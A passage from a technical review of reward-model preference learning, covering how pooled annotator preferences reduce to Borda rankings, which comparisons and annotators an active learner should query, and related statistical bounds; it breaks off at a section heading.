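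The distribution of repeated ratings can also help distinguish error from a difference in values. If annotators share a view and make random errors, their scores should cluster around one value, whereas two groups with different views should produce two clusters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated ratings often form polarised clusters, and that its reward model predicts distributions with several peaks more often for answers that divided annotators more. HelpSteer2 has only three to five ratings per answer, so some clusters will appear by chance.

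During data processing, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes logically inconsistent labels as errors but treats disagreements as genuine if they leave the basic preference intact. This suits annotators who differ over how good an answer is, but it doesn't help when two groups rank the answers in opposite orders.

Ordinary reward models handle disagreement badly, whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small difference between two predicted scores indicated strong disagreement among annotators. They measured this with AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Bradley-Terry reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when the training data included every annotator's label. Models that predicted a spread of utilities for each answer scored between 0.58 and 0.65, and predicted which answer people preferred about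 as well as the Bradley-Terry models did. An AI annotator had the same problem on MultiPref, where it declared a winner in 73.8% of pairs on which people's preferences diverged and 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed.

### What pooling does

A pooled Bradley-Terry model fits one utility to everyone's labels. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that such a model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

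The proof assumes unlimited labels and queries that cover all pairs equally often. It also assumes that the model can give each option any utility, with a small penalty on large values to ensure a single best fit. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly.

This result holds because, without the small penalty, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts exactly as many total wins for each option as the option actually had. If it predicted too few, raising that option's utility would improve the fit. In this model, an option with a higher utility also has more predicted wins, so the utilities must be in the same order as the win totals. The penalty shrinks the utilities but doesn't change their order.

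Consider three answers. Suppose 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody errs. A beats B in 60% of comparisons and also beats C in 60%, so A is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other by majority. B beats C every time. If the learner asks about all three pairs equally often, the win rates add up as follows:

- A: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- B: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4
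- C: 0.4 + 0 = 0.4

The fitted model therefore puts B first, although most annotators prefer A to B. Its predictions match the totals but get every pair wrong:

| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that there are mixtures of Bradley-Terry annotators that no single Bradley-Terry model can represent, whatever its utilities. This isn't true of every mixture. With only two options, for instance, a single utility gap can match any split in annotators' preferences.

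Three options are enough for the problem to appear, even if annotators make errors. In one example, 60% of annotators have utilities of 6, 3 and 0 for options A, B and C, the other 40% have utilities of 0, 6 and 3, and everyone's β is 1. A then beats B 57% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A beating C must equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. A model that matches the first two rates therefore gives A a 96% chance of beating C, but A actually beats C 62% of the time.

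Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to pooled preferences still ranks options by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option, and a mild further condition holds. Ordinary noise can meet these conditions, but they fail when some options divide people much more than others do.

Pooling can also combine comparisons made under different instructions. In Bai and colleagues' data, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these comparisons and tested them with jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer in 3.7% of cases, and one trained on both sets did so in 25.1%. The rate for training on both sets fell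 to 13.4% when the model predicted a range of possible utilities for each answer and judged the answer by the low end.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that, in its early experiments, reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant features such as text format.

### Why the choice of queries matters

If the learner in the A, B, C example compares only A and B, A ranks first. With all three pairs in the data, the order depends on how often the learner asks about each pair. If it compares A with B w times as often as it compares each of the other pairs, the fitted utilities of A and B are equal when 0.6w + 0.6 = 0.4w + 1. This gives w = 2, which means half of all queries compare A with B. A ranks first when the share is higher than that.

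No annotator has changed their mind, and more data would not remove the effect. If everyone shared one utility and the Bradley-Terry model were correct, the choice of queries would affect only how quickly the estimates became precise. When annotators' values differ, the choice of queries also changes what the estimates converge to. An active learner that favors close comparisons would keep querying A and B, the pair whose outcome is least certain under the fitted model, and would eventually rank A first, whereas a learner that queried all pairs equally would rank B first.

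Everyone prefers B to C, yet comparisons with C determine whether A or B comes first.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. They estimated utilities for different groups of respondents and calculated the Borda ranking of the answers. For 306 questions (20%), the ranking changed when they altered how often each answer appeared in comparisons, and for 136 the top answer changed. For half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough. These results were calculated from real survey responses, but nobody had compared the answers in pairs.

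### What should the learner estimate?

In the example, most people prefer A, but 40% like it least, and nobody ranks B last. Which answer is right depends on what the utility is meant to represent, and the people running the project have to decide that. The same choice arises in dueling bandits, where regret can be measured against the Condorcet winner or the Borda winner.

The share of people who prefer one answer to another is the easiest target, because pooled labels estimate it directly. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate how ten people would divide over each of 150 pairs. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.802 for prompts with one correct answer, but at only 0.572 for prompts with several. Predicting the share helps show where people disagree. But always choosing the more popular answer amounts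 to majority rule, as Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge.

Average utility also reflects how strongly people feel. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, everyone gives one answer a utility of 0.5. A second answer gets 1 from 90% of people and −10 from the other 10%, who find it offensive. The second answer wins 56% of comparisons, but its average utility is −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the first.

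Shirali and colleagues recommend using annotators' average utility, but it generally can't be recovered from anonymous labels. Labels from the same person on two comparisons allow an approximate correction, because they help in estimating how much utility gaps vary between people. A more exact method has every type of annotator judge every pair and keeps only the unanimous verdicts, which wastes the split ones. For Bradley-Terry annotators, the odds that everyone picks A rather than everyone picking B depend on the sum of their utility gaps, and dividing that sum by the number of types gives the average gap. In a test with three simulated types who liked long, short or medium-length text, this method's reward model agreed with the average utility in 93.9% of cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary pooling.

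A deeper problem with the average is that labels don't put different people's utilities on a common scale. Shirali and colleagues assume that all annotators follow the same choice formula. If one group is simply more attentive, its higher β will look like stronger feelings, and the average will give its preferences more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous if a small group holds them.

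A project could instead aim to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training on all users' pooled preferences would make the chatbot mention the grants less often, which would greatly harm the students who need them. Prioritizing the worst-off group would prevent this.

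Identifying the worst-off group requires a zero point for each group's utilities, which can't be inferred from labels. Suppose one group gives A and B utilities of 2 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 1. The lowest utility is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B is the better choice. Adding 10 to both of the second group's utilities leaves every label unchanged, but the lowest utilities become 2 for A and 1 for B, so A is now better. Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted sums, such as the average, avoid this problem. A project could measure each group's gain over some default answer, but choosing the default would be a value judgement. Shirali and colleagues also accept that policymakers may have good reasons to give disadvantaged people more weight, which a weighted sum allows.

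Fitting a separate utility to each group shows what a minority wants and avoids combining the groups' preferences. It works best when group membership explains the disagreement, as age partly did in Xu and colleagues' toxicity data. On ratings of conversations between doctors and patients, a simple model given only which annotator had rated which item predicted ratings better than a language model fine-tuned with descriptions of the annotators' demographics. A person's past ratings can therefore be more useful than their group for predicting how they will rate new items.

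Fitting a separate utility for each person is the extreme form of this approach, and it suits questions of taste, such as how long an answer should be. It is a poor guide where people need a shared standard, which Shirali and colleagues suggest may be needed for truth and safety. It also requires enough labels from each person to fit a model, and preferences stable enough to be worth fitting, which the annotator who rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0 may not have had.

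## Which comparisons are worth asking about?

If annotators share one set of utilities and depart from it only by mistake, a learner that chooses its comparisons well can reach the same eventual ranking with far fewer labels. This matters because a language model can always write more answers, so labels will only ever cover a small share of the possible comparisons.

### What one comparison reveals

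A reward model usually represents each option as a list of numbers, called features, and estimates a weight for each. The option's utility, written w·x, is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. In a reward model built on a language model, the features can be the outputs of the network's last layer before the score. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 of these features, according to Liu and colleagues.

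In a comparison between options i and j, only the feature difference z = xᵢ − xⱼ matters. With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry chance that i wins is p = 1/(1 + exp(−w·z)). Let y be 1 if the annotator picks i and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is then

y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Differentiating this with respect to w gives (y − p)z, which shows how strongly the label pulls on the weights. If i had a 99% chance of winning and wins, y − p is only 0.01 and the weights barely move. Fisher information is the average of this slope multiplied by itself, over the two possible labels. The average of (y − p)² is p(1 − p), so one comparison has the information

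I = p(1 − p) zzᵀ

Here zzᵀ is the outer product of z, the square table of products of every two entries of z. Information from independent comparisons adds up. With many labels, the inverse of the summed information approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, whose diagonal holds their squared standard errors.

The factor p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the label is. It is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so a label on an evenly matched pair gives about as much information as 25 labels on a lopsided pair with the same z. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about how good either player is. The factor zzᵀ measures how much the options differ, and in which features. If two answers have the same features, z is zero and the label gives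 no information about the weights, even though p is 50%.

With a single feature, the two factors pull against each other, because a larger difference also makes the result more predictable. The table assumes that the feature's weight is 1:

| Feature difference | Chance that the better option wins | p(1 − p) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.249 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
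| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.007 | 0.17 |

The most informative comparison here is one that the better option wins 92% of the time. With several features, a learner can often do better by comparing options whose large differences cancel out. If one answer is much more accurate and the other much friendlier, the comparison may be close even though z is large, and the label helps show how annotators trade accuracy against friendliness.

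### Acquisition rules

Uncertainty sampling uses only the factor p(1 − p). It requests a label for the pair whose predicted p is closest to 50%. Herde and colleagues describe a common version that maximises the entropy of the predicted label, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With two possible labels, this version selects the same pair.

The rule's weakness is that p is only the model's current prediction, and a prediction of 50% can mean either that annotators are evenly split or that the model has no relevant data. Suppose answers have two features, whether they use bullet points and whether they include a worked example. Before seeing any labels, the learner treats each feature's weight as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. It then collects 400 labels on pairs that differ only in bullet points, and annotators split evenly. It has no labels on worked examples.

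| | Pair differs only in bullet points | Pair differs only in a worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Labels so far | 400, split evenly | None |
| Predicted chance of winning | 50% | 50% |
| Standard error of the weight | 0.1 | 2 |
| Prediction if the weight is one standard error lower or higher | 48% or 52% | 12% or 88% |
| Expected information gain from one more label | 0.002 bits | 0.33 bits |
| Increase in the determinant from one more label | 0.25% | 100% |

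Suppose a learner has collected 400 labels on pairs of responses that differ in their use of bullet points, and the labels show that annotators have no preference, so the next label will be as unpredictable as a coin flip. Annotators may have a strong preference about worked examples, but the learner has no labels on them yet. Uncertainty sampling scores a bullet-point pair and a worked-example pair equally because the learner's predicted probability is 50% for both, even though a label on the second could be more informative.

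A learner can separate them by measuring how much several models disagree. It keeps a number of models that all fit the labels so far and asks about the pair on which their predictions vary most. In experiments with ratings, Gopalakrishnan and Soni fitted a linear model, made ten versions of it by drawing each weight at random from its 90% confidence interval, and used the variance of the ten predictions to measure uncertainty. Ten models give only a rough estimate of the variance, and drawing each weight separately ignores correlations between the weight estimates. But even a rough version of the method would choose the worked example.

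Expected information gain makes the same idea exact. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

H(average of p) is the learner's uncertainty about the next label, and the average of H(p) is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the weights. If two equally plausible models predict 95% and 5%, the average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so a label is expected to provide the difference, 0.71 bits, of information about the weights. If both models predict 50%, the label provides none. This rule is often called BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, and it requires a model that tracks which weights are still plausible.

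D-optimal design works from the Fisher information instead. The learner adds up the information from its comparisons in a matrix A and chooses further comparisons to make the determinant of A as large as possible. This shrinks the volume of the region in which the true weights plausibly lie. Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) × zᵀA⁻¹z

where zᵀA⁻¹z is the squared standard error of the estimated utility gap. The best next comparison is therefore one whose gap the learner doesn't know and whose label isn't a foregone conclusion. Shen and colleagues point out that when the uncertainty about the weights is normally distributed, minimising its entropy amounts to D-optimal design, so this rule and expected information gain largely agree. They also recommend adding a small starting amount to A, as the prior does in the example, because the determinant is otherwise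 zero until the comparisons cover every feature.

The problem of the wasted 401st label also appears in simulation. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, simulated 100 pairs with 15 features. Sixty pairs had large utility gaps and differed from one another in many ways, while the other forty were near-ties that all depended on the same combination of features. Uncertainty sampling kept selecting the near-ties and learned little about anything else. It confidently settled far fewer pairs than any other method they tried, including random choice.

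Simulations in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) suggest the opposite. They ranked items such as essays, and choosing the pair with the highest entropy gave the most accurate rankings at low and moderate noise. The task probably explains the difference. The model gives each item its own utility, with no shared features, and most mistakes in a ranking are between neighbours, which are also the pairs with predicted outcomes closest to 50%. At the highest noise levels, where even items several places apart look like ties, rankings were better when each comparison was chosen for the largest expected increase in the spread of the estimated utilities relative to their uncertainty.

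Some rules have goals other than estimating the weights accurately. Shen and colleagues describe one that picks the pair with the largest predicted difference in utility, the opposite of uncertainty sampling. The labels it collects are mostly predictable, but it can make sense when the goal is only to find excellent answers and check the ones the model rates highest. Expected error reduction, which Herde and colleagues describe, retrains the model with each possible label for each candidate pair and picks the pair that leaves the lowest expected error. This goal is closest to what most projects want, but the method takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 candidate pairs and two possible labels each, choosing one query would require 20,000 rounds of training.

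Annotators usually work in parallel, so the learner has to choose many comparisons at once. The 500 pairs with the highest individual scores may include many near-copies that provide the same information. The determinant of a whole batch accounts for this overlap, but finding the best batch means searching an enormous number of combinations. Shen and colleagues avoid this search by starting with the whole pool in the batch, calculating how much the determinant would fall as each pair's weight is reduced, and keeping the pairs that would lower it most. Two identical pairs get identical scores under this method, so it can still select both.

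### Asking the same question again

A learner can also request several labels for the same comparison. If each label is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of three labels is right 78% of the time and the majority of five 84%, so the second pair of extra labels improves accuracy less than the first.

For estimating utilities, labeling a new pair is usually better than relabeling an old one. Three labels on one pair provide three times the information of one label, but only about one combination of features. One label on each of three different pairs provides a similar amount of information, spread over more combinations. Spreading the labels over more pairs also gave a better ranking in Chen and colleagues' simulation.

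Taking a majority vote also discards information, because a 2–1 split suggests a smaller utility gap than a 3–0 split. At 70% accuracy, the majority vote carries about two thirds of the Fisher information in the three separate labels. Projects that repeat comparisons should therefore fit the model to every label.

Repeating labels makes more sense when new pairs are expensive. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) studied classification with cheap, error-prone annotators and found that labelling every item several times could help considerably when preparing each item also cost money. Suppose a pair of legal answers costs 3 units to prepare and 1 unit per label. A budget of 120 pays for 30 pairs with one label each or 20 pairs with three labels each. The second plan provides twice as many labels for two thirds as many pairs, which may well be worthwhile. The paper also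 found that relabelling selected items was generally better than relabelling all of them. Its preferred method chose items where the existing labels were mixed and a model trained on the data gave uncertain predictions.

A method that selects the items with the most mixed labels will keep selecting near-ties, because their labels stay mixed however many are collected. Hoeffding's inequality (1963) limits how many labels are needed. If each label favours the better option with probability ½ + γ, the chance that the majority of n independent labels is wrong is at most exp(−2nγ²). Setting this bound to 5% gives n = ln(20)/(2γ²), so about 1.5/γ² labels are enough.

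| True split | Labels for 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's bound | By direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 75/25 | 24 | 9 |
| 55/45 | 600 | about 270 |
| 51/49 | 15,000 | about 6,800 |

The bound is conservative because it holds for any bounded data, but both columns grow the same way. Making the margin five times smaller takes at least 25 times as many labels.

Careless labels have a similar effect. If annotators replace 30% of their answers with coin flips, every margin over 50% shrinks by 30%, and the bound roughly doubles. Jayasinghe and colleagues found that this much random labelling hardly affected their rankings at moderate noise. This is not very surprising, because a ranking that already has enough labels can stay accurate when those labels become somewhat less informative.

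Few projects can collect 600 labels for one pair, and most have no reason to. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, a 55/45 split corresponds to a utility gap of 0.2, so choosing the wrong option loses very little utility. The model can also infer the direction of a small gap from other pairs that involve the same features. The 600 labels are necessary only if the learner must determine which option in that pair is preferred and has no other relevant data.

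### How much choosing can save

In learning-theory results, the number of labels that active learning can save depends on how common near-ties are. The learner predicts which option in each pair is more popular. Its target error, ε, is how much more often it may disagree with a new label than the best available predictor does.

In the most favourable case, called *Massart noise*, no pair is close to a tie. Annotators pick the more popular option in every pair with probability at least ½ + γ, for some fixed γ above zero. Suppose they prefer a brief answer for simple questions and a detailed one for complex questions, and the learner has to find the cutoff among 1,000 questions sorted by complexity. It can start in the middle and halve the range each time, finishing in ten steps. If labels are right at least 75% of the time, 43 labels per step, or 430 in total, are enough for the whole search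 to succeed with probability 95%.

With a million questions, the search takes twenty steps and 960 labels. A learner that chose questions at random would have to label 950,000 of them for a 95% chance of including the one next to the cutoff. When choosing questions works this well, the number of labels grows with the logarithm of 1/ε instead of with 1/ε. Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, showed that savings on this scale are still possible when the rate of random label errors stays below a fixed limit of less than one half. The savings also depend on how many possibilities each question can rule out. A cutoff on a line is ideal for halving, but with many features there may be no question that rules out half of the remaining possibilities.

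*Tsybakov noise* allows near-ties as long as they are rare. The share of pairs whose split is within t of 50/50 must be at most C × t^α, where C and α are positive constants. A larger α means fewer near-ties. Preference data often resemble the case α = 1. The Bradley-Terry probability changes steadily as the utility gap passes through zero, so if gaps are spread evenly around zero, halving t halves the share of pairs within t of 50/50.

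In the cutoff example, α = 1 means that annotators become less and less decided as questions approach the cutoff. Misplacing the cutoff by a small distance h causes wrong predictions on a share h of the questions. Each wrong prediction adds an amount proportional to h to the error, so ε is proportional to h². Margins at that distance are also proportional to h, and detecting them takes about 1/h² labels, or 1/ε. If the learner draws questions at random, only a share h of its labels fall close enough to help, so it needs about 1/h³ labels, or 1/ε^1.5. Cutting the error to a quarter therefore takes four times as many labels if the learner chooses its questions and eight times as many if it draws them at random.

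The savings can be much smaller if there is no limit on near-ties, or if no model of the chosen kind fits the annotators. Kääriäinen proved that in the worst case an active learner needs a number of labels proportional to (ν/ε)², where ν is the error rate of the best available predictor.

For example, suppose 20% of all comparisons are of one type, on which annotators split 52.5/47.5, and the rest are obvious. Even the best predictor is wrong on almost half of the difficult 20%, so ν is nearly 10%. Predicting the wrong side for that type adds 1% to the error rate. By Hoeffding's bound, ruling this out takes about 2,400 labels, even if the learner asks only about that type. With a split of 51.25/48.75, the added error falls to 0.5% and the number of labels rises to about 9,600. A learner that draws comparisons at random needs five times as many labels in both cases, because only one in five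 is of the difficult type. Choosing comparisons still saves 80% of the labels, but the saving no longer grows as the target error rate gets stricter.

These bounds describe the worst problem of each kind, so a given dataset may be easier. They suggest that choosing comparisons carefully should save many labels on questions where annotators are mostly decided but the learner doesn't yet know their answers.

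### Guarantees for preference learning

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, proved that choosing prompts at random can fail badly. Their example has N prompts with two answers each. Let z be the first answer's features minus the second's. On all but one prompt, the answers differ only in the first feature, with z = (1, 0). On the remaining prompt, z = (−½, √3/2). The true weights are α × (½, √3/2), so the first answer is better by α/2 on every prompt.

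With N = 1,000 and 50 random labels, the learner will probably never draw the odd prompt. It gets 50 labels favoring the first answer, puts all the weight on the first feature, and ranks the second answer higher on the odd prompt. Das and colleagues set α so that labels are 99.9% accurate, which makes the loss on that prompt 6.9 units of utility. The learner incurs this loss at least 90% of the time.

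The example is extreme by design. Only one prompt carries information about the second feature, and success is measured by the loss on the worst prompt. The average loss over all 1,000 prompts is 0.007. The result matters most for projects that need to handle rare cases well, such as an unusual medical question.

Their method, *active preference optimization*, selects the pair whose utility gap has the largest standard error. This is the pair with the largest zᵀH⁻¹z, where H is the Fisher information collected so far plus a small constant. Unlike D-optimal design, the rule does not multiply by the new pair's own p(1 − p), so it may select a pair whose label is already predictable. In the example, it would soon select the odd prompt, because nothing else reduces the uncertainty about the second feature.

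The guarantee holds if utilities are a weighted sum of known, fixed features, the features and weights have limited size, and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. After T labels, the loss on the worst prompt is then at most of order d√(κ/T), where d is the number of features, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the size of the weights. The constant κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over all pairs and allowed weights, where p is the probability that one item in the pair is preferred to the other. If the largest possible utility gap is 5, κ is about 150, and if it is 10, κ is about 22,000. The number of labels needed for a given bound grows in proportion to κ, and halving the bound takes four times as many labels.

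For their experiments, Das and colleagues simplified the method by leaving p(1 − p) out of H as well. The scores then depend only on the features of the pairs, not on any label, so with fixed features the learner could choose all its queries before annotation starts.

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) base the method in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* on this simplification, treating p(1 − p) as constant. A D-optimal design would otherwise need p, which depends on the weights that the learner is trying to find. They assume that the weight vector and every option's feature vector have length at most 1, so no utility gap can exceed 2 and p(1 − p) always lies between 0.105 and 0.25. Treating it as constant then misjudges a pair's information by a factor of at most 2.4. If gaps could reach 10, the factor would be about 5,500, so the simplification works better when preferences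 are mild than when they are strong.

Without p, the best design is a fixed set of probabilities for drawing each pair, which a standard optimisation program can calculate. The probabilities that maximise the determinant also minimise the largest uncertainty about any pair, a result that extends a 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz. With d features, at most d(d + 1)/2 pairs need a probability above zero, however large the pool is. That is 666 pairs for 36 features but over eight million for LLaMA 7B's 4,096, so in practice the method needs a short list of features.

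Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the largest squared prediction error falls in proportion to d²/n after n labels, and that the chance of ordering a given pair wrongly falls exponentially with n times the square of its utility gap. They tried a design that updates p as labels arrive and saw no benefit for comparisons between two options. They simulated all the feedback in their tests using the choice model that their method assumes, so the tests provide little evidence about annotators who depart from it.

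Zhao and Jun object that these designs reduce uncertainty everywhere, including where it no longer matters. Suppose the estimated utility gap is 2 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.4 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but only the second pair's winner is still in doubt. Zhao and Jun aim to predict the winner of every pair in the pool. They argue that a reward model should also rank the second- and third-best answers correctly, which the loss on the best answer doesn't measure.

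Their design minimises the largest value of

zᵀH⁻¹z / (w·z)²

over all pairs, where H is the Fisher information per label. The numerator is the uncertainty about a pair's gap, and the denominator is the square of the gap itself. Since the learner does not know the gaps, it works in rounds. It estimates the weights, drops every pair whose estimated gap is clearly different from zero, and designs the next round for the pairs that remain. The smallest achievable value, ρ*, measures how hard that particular pool is, and the leading term in the number of labels is proportional to it. A pool without close contests has a small ρ*, whereas the guarantee for active preference optimization does not depend on how close the contests in the pool really are. Mukherjee and colleagues' bound on ordering errors does depend on the gaps, but their design ignores them when it chooses comparisons.

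Zhao and Jun also offer a simpler rule, which selects the pair with the largest value of the confidence interval's half-width minus the absolute estimated gap. This value is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for the doubtful pair above and −0.5 for the settled one. They compare their rule with that of Das and colleagues on a pool where each pair isolates one of d features, and every feature has weight 1 except one, whose weight is a small number ε. Settling a pair takes about 1/gap² labels. Das and colleagues' rule spreads its labels almost evenly and needs about d/ε², while Zhao and Jun's stops selecting easy pairs and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

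The theory assumes fixed features, one set of weights for everyone and no exact ties. An exact tie has no winner, so the search for one would never end. As a gap approaches zero, the number of labels needed grows without limit, as it does in Hoeffding's bound. In the example with 100 features, half of the 200 labels go to a pair that annotators split 52.5/47.5. If it doesn't matter which of two such answers a project's system prefers, the project could stop the search below some minimum gap and avoid collecting those labels.

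Zhao and Jun prove that no equally reliable method can do much better than ρ*, but how much better their proof allows depends on the largest utility gap in the pool. Their upper limit on the ratio between ρ* and the corresponding term in the lower bound is below 1 for gaps up to 1, about 19 for gaps up to 5 and over 2,700 for gaps up to 10. The proof also leaves out the other terms in the label count, which can be far larger. Their method begins with a warm-up round that first estimates the weights. For a pool like their simulated one, with 100 pairs, 15 features and 95% confidence, the formula for that round gives over six million labels, but they used 75 in the simulation.

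Choosing queries in response to earlier labels also violates an assumption of the standard formulas for confidence intervals, which is that the choice of comparisons did not depend on the answers. To make their guarantee valid, Zhao and Jun have the learner ask every question again at the end and fit the final model to the new answers alone, which doubles the number of labels after the warm-up. Jayasinghe and colleagues avoid the second round by mixing in some random comparisons, and prove that the estimates still converge to the correct utilities. They also cite a warning from educational testing that adaptive choice inflates the usual reliability scores, so a ranking built this way can look more trustworthy than it is.

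## Which annotator should be asked?

A rule that scores comparisons by p(1 − p) treats all annotators alike. Annotators differ in how often they make mistakes, what they charge and which topics they know, so a learner can also choose who answers each question.

### Annotators as arms of a bandit

Ideally, a learner would send its questions to the best annotator, but if the annotators' quality is unknown, it can only identify the best one by also collecting labels from the others. In bandit theory, each available option is called an arm. Padmanabhan, Bhat and colleagues treat the annotators as the arms in *A Robust UCB Scheme for Active Learning in Regression from Strategic Crowds* (2016).

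Their annotators give numbers, such as a score for a wine, instead of preference labels. Each number is the true value plus random noise, and the variance of the noise differs between annotators. Under this model, the learner should look for the item and annotator with the largest value of

(squared standard error of the model's prediction for the item) / (annotator's noise variance)

The numerator depends only on the item and the denominator only on the annotator. The learner can therefore pick the item it is least sure about and, separately, the least noisy annotator, who is the best choice for every item.

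The learner has to estimate the variances as it works. After each answer, it squares the difference between the annotator's number and the model's prediction, and it averages these squares to estimate that annotator's variance. It then assigns the next item by an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, choosing whoever looks best after adding a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as an annotator answers more questions. Someone with a mediocre record over five answers can therefore be chosen over someone with a slightly better record over fifty. Because a single huge error could distort a good annotator's average, Padmanabhan and colleagues use a version that ignores squares above a limit that rises over time.

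Regret here is the extra noise variance that the learner accepts by not always asking the best annotator. After T labels, the expected regret is at most the sum, over all the worse annotators, of

32u ln T / Δ + 5Δ

Here Δ is the annotator's variance minus the best annotator's, and u is an upper limit on the average fourth power of the noise. Since ln T grows more slowly than T, the share of labels that go to worse annotators falls towards zero. But the guarantee is weak for small budgets. Suppose two annotators have variances of 0.5 and 1, so that u can be 3. Always asking the worse one adds 0.5 of excess variance per label, and the bound is no better than this until the learner has collected about 3,100 labels.

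The rule did better than its guarantee in tests on house prices and wine quality. The housing data left only about 340 items to label, yet the learner's predictions were more accurate than when it picked annotators at random. The annotators were simulated, and their noise was unbiased, as the method assumes. Real annotators who share a bias would pull the model's predictions towards their answers and then look accurate, as Ben and Carl did.

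Preference labels make the bandit harder to set up. A label is either right or wrong, so the learner has no error sizes to average. The chance of an error also depends on the pair being compared, so an annotator's record partly reflects which pairs they were given.

### Paying for answers

Pinar Donmez and Jaime Carbonell introduced *proactive learning* in 2008 to drop four assumptions common in active learning: that there is only one annotator, who is never wrong, always answers and always charges the same. Their learner picks the question and the annotator together, aiming for the most value from a fixed budget.

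Suppose an expert gives numerical labels with a noise variance of 0.5 and charges 3 units per answer, while crowd workers give labels with a variance of 1 and charge 1 unit. For 3 units, the learner can buy one expert answer or three crowd answers, whose average has a variance of 0.33. The crowd is the better choice whenever the expert charges more than twice as much per answer. If crowd workers charge for every question but answer only half of them, the learner gets an average of 1.5 crowd answers for 3 units, and the expert is the better choice.

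The calculation assumes that the crowd workers' errors are independent. If three answers share the same bias, averaging them does not remove it. This is a particular concern with AI judges, which are often the cheapest annotators available.

### Why the most reliable annotator may teach less

An annotator who gives preference labels can be too reliable to be useful. Once a learner has established that A is better than B, it can estimate the size of the gap only from how often the annotator mistakenly prefers B, which happens less as the gap grows. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues use this fact to choose annotators in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*.

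The Fisher information that one label provides about the utility gap is

β² p(1 − p)

where p is the chance that this annotator picks the better option. A higher β increases the first factor, because the annotator's choices respond more strongly to any change in the gap. It also brings p closer to 1, which reduces the second factor. The table shows the combined effect:

| β | Errors at a gap of 0.5 | Information | Errors at a gap of 3 | Information |
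|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 46% | 0.02 | 29% | 0.018 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 0.15 | 8% | 0.049 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.79 | 0.2% | 0.010 |
| 5 | 8% | 1.75 | almost none | almost none |

At a gap of 0.5, the most reliable annotator in the table is the most informative. At a gap of 3, a label from the annotator with β = 0.8 provides about five times as much information as one from the annotator with β = 2. Over 100 such comparisons, the annotator with β = 2 has a 78% chance of making no mistakes, and a perfect record fits a gap of 10 even better than a gap of 3. The annotator with β = 0.8 makes about eight mistakes in 100, which is enough to estimate the gap at roughly 3 ± 0.5.

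The information is greatest when β times the gap is about 2.4, at which point the annotator picks the better option 92% of the time. The best β is therefore 0.8 for a gap of 3 and 4.8 for a gap of 0.5.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove the corresponding result for D-optimal design. With β included, one more label multiplies the determinant by

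1 + β² p(1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹z

where z is again the feature difference and H the information collected so far. For a given pair, only β² p(1 − p) depends on the annotator, and it can fall as β rises. Their Theorem 1 therefore states that the annotator with the highest β is not necessarily the most informative.

They infer that legal questions should not go only to lawyers, since people from other fields can have useful insights. The theorem supports this advice less than it may seem to. Everyone in the model has the same utilities, so non-lawyers contribute no perspective that lawyers lack. They differ only in making more mistakes, which helps when the learner needs to know the size of a utility gap between two options that is so wide that lawyers almost never err.

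### Choosing by the expected improvement

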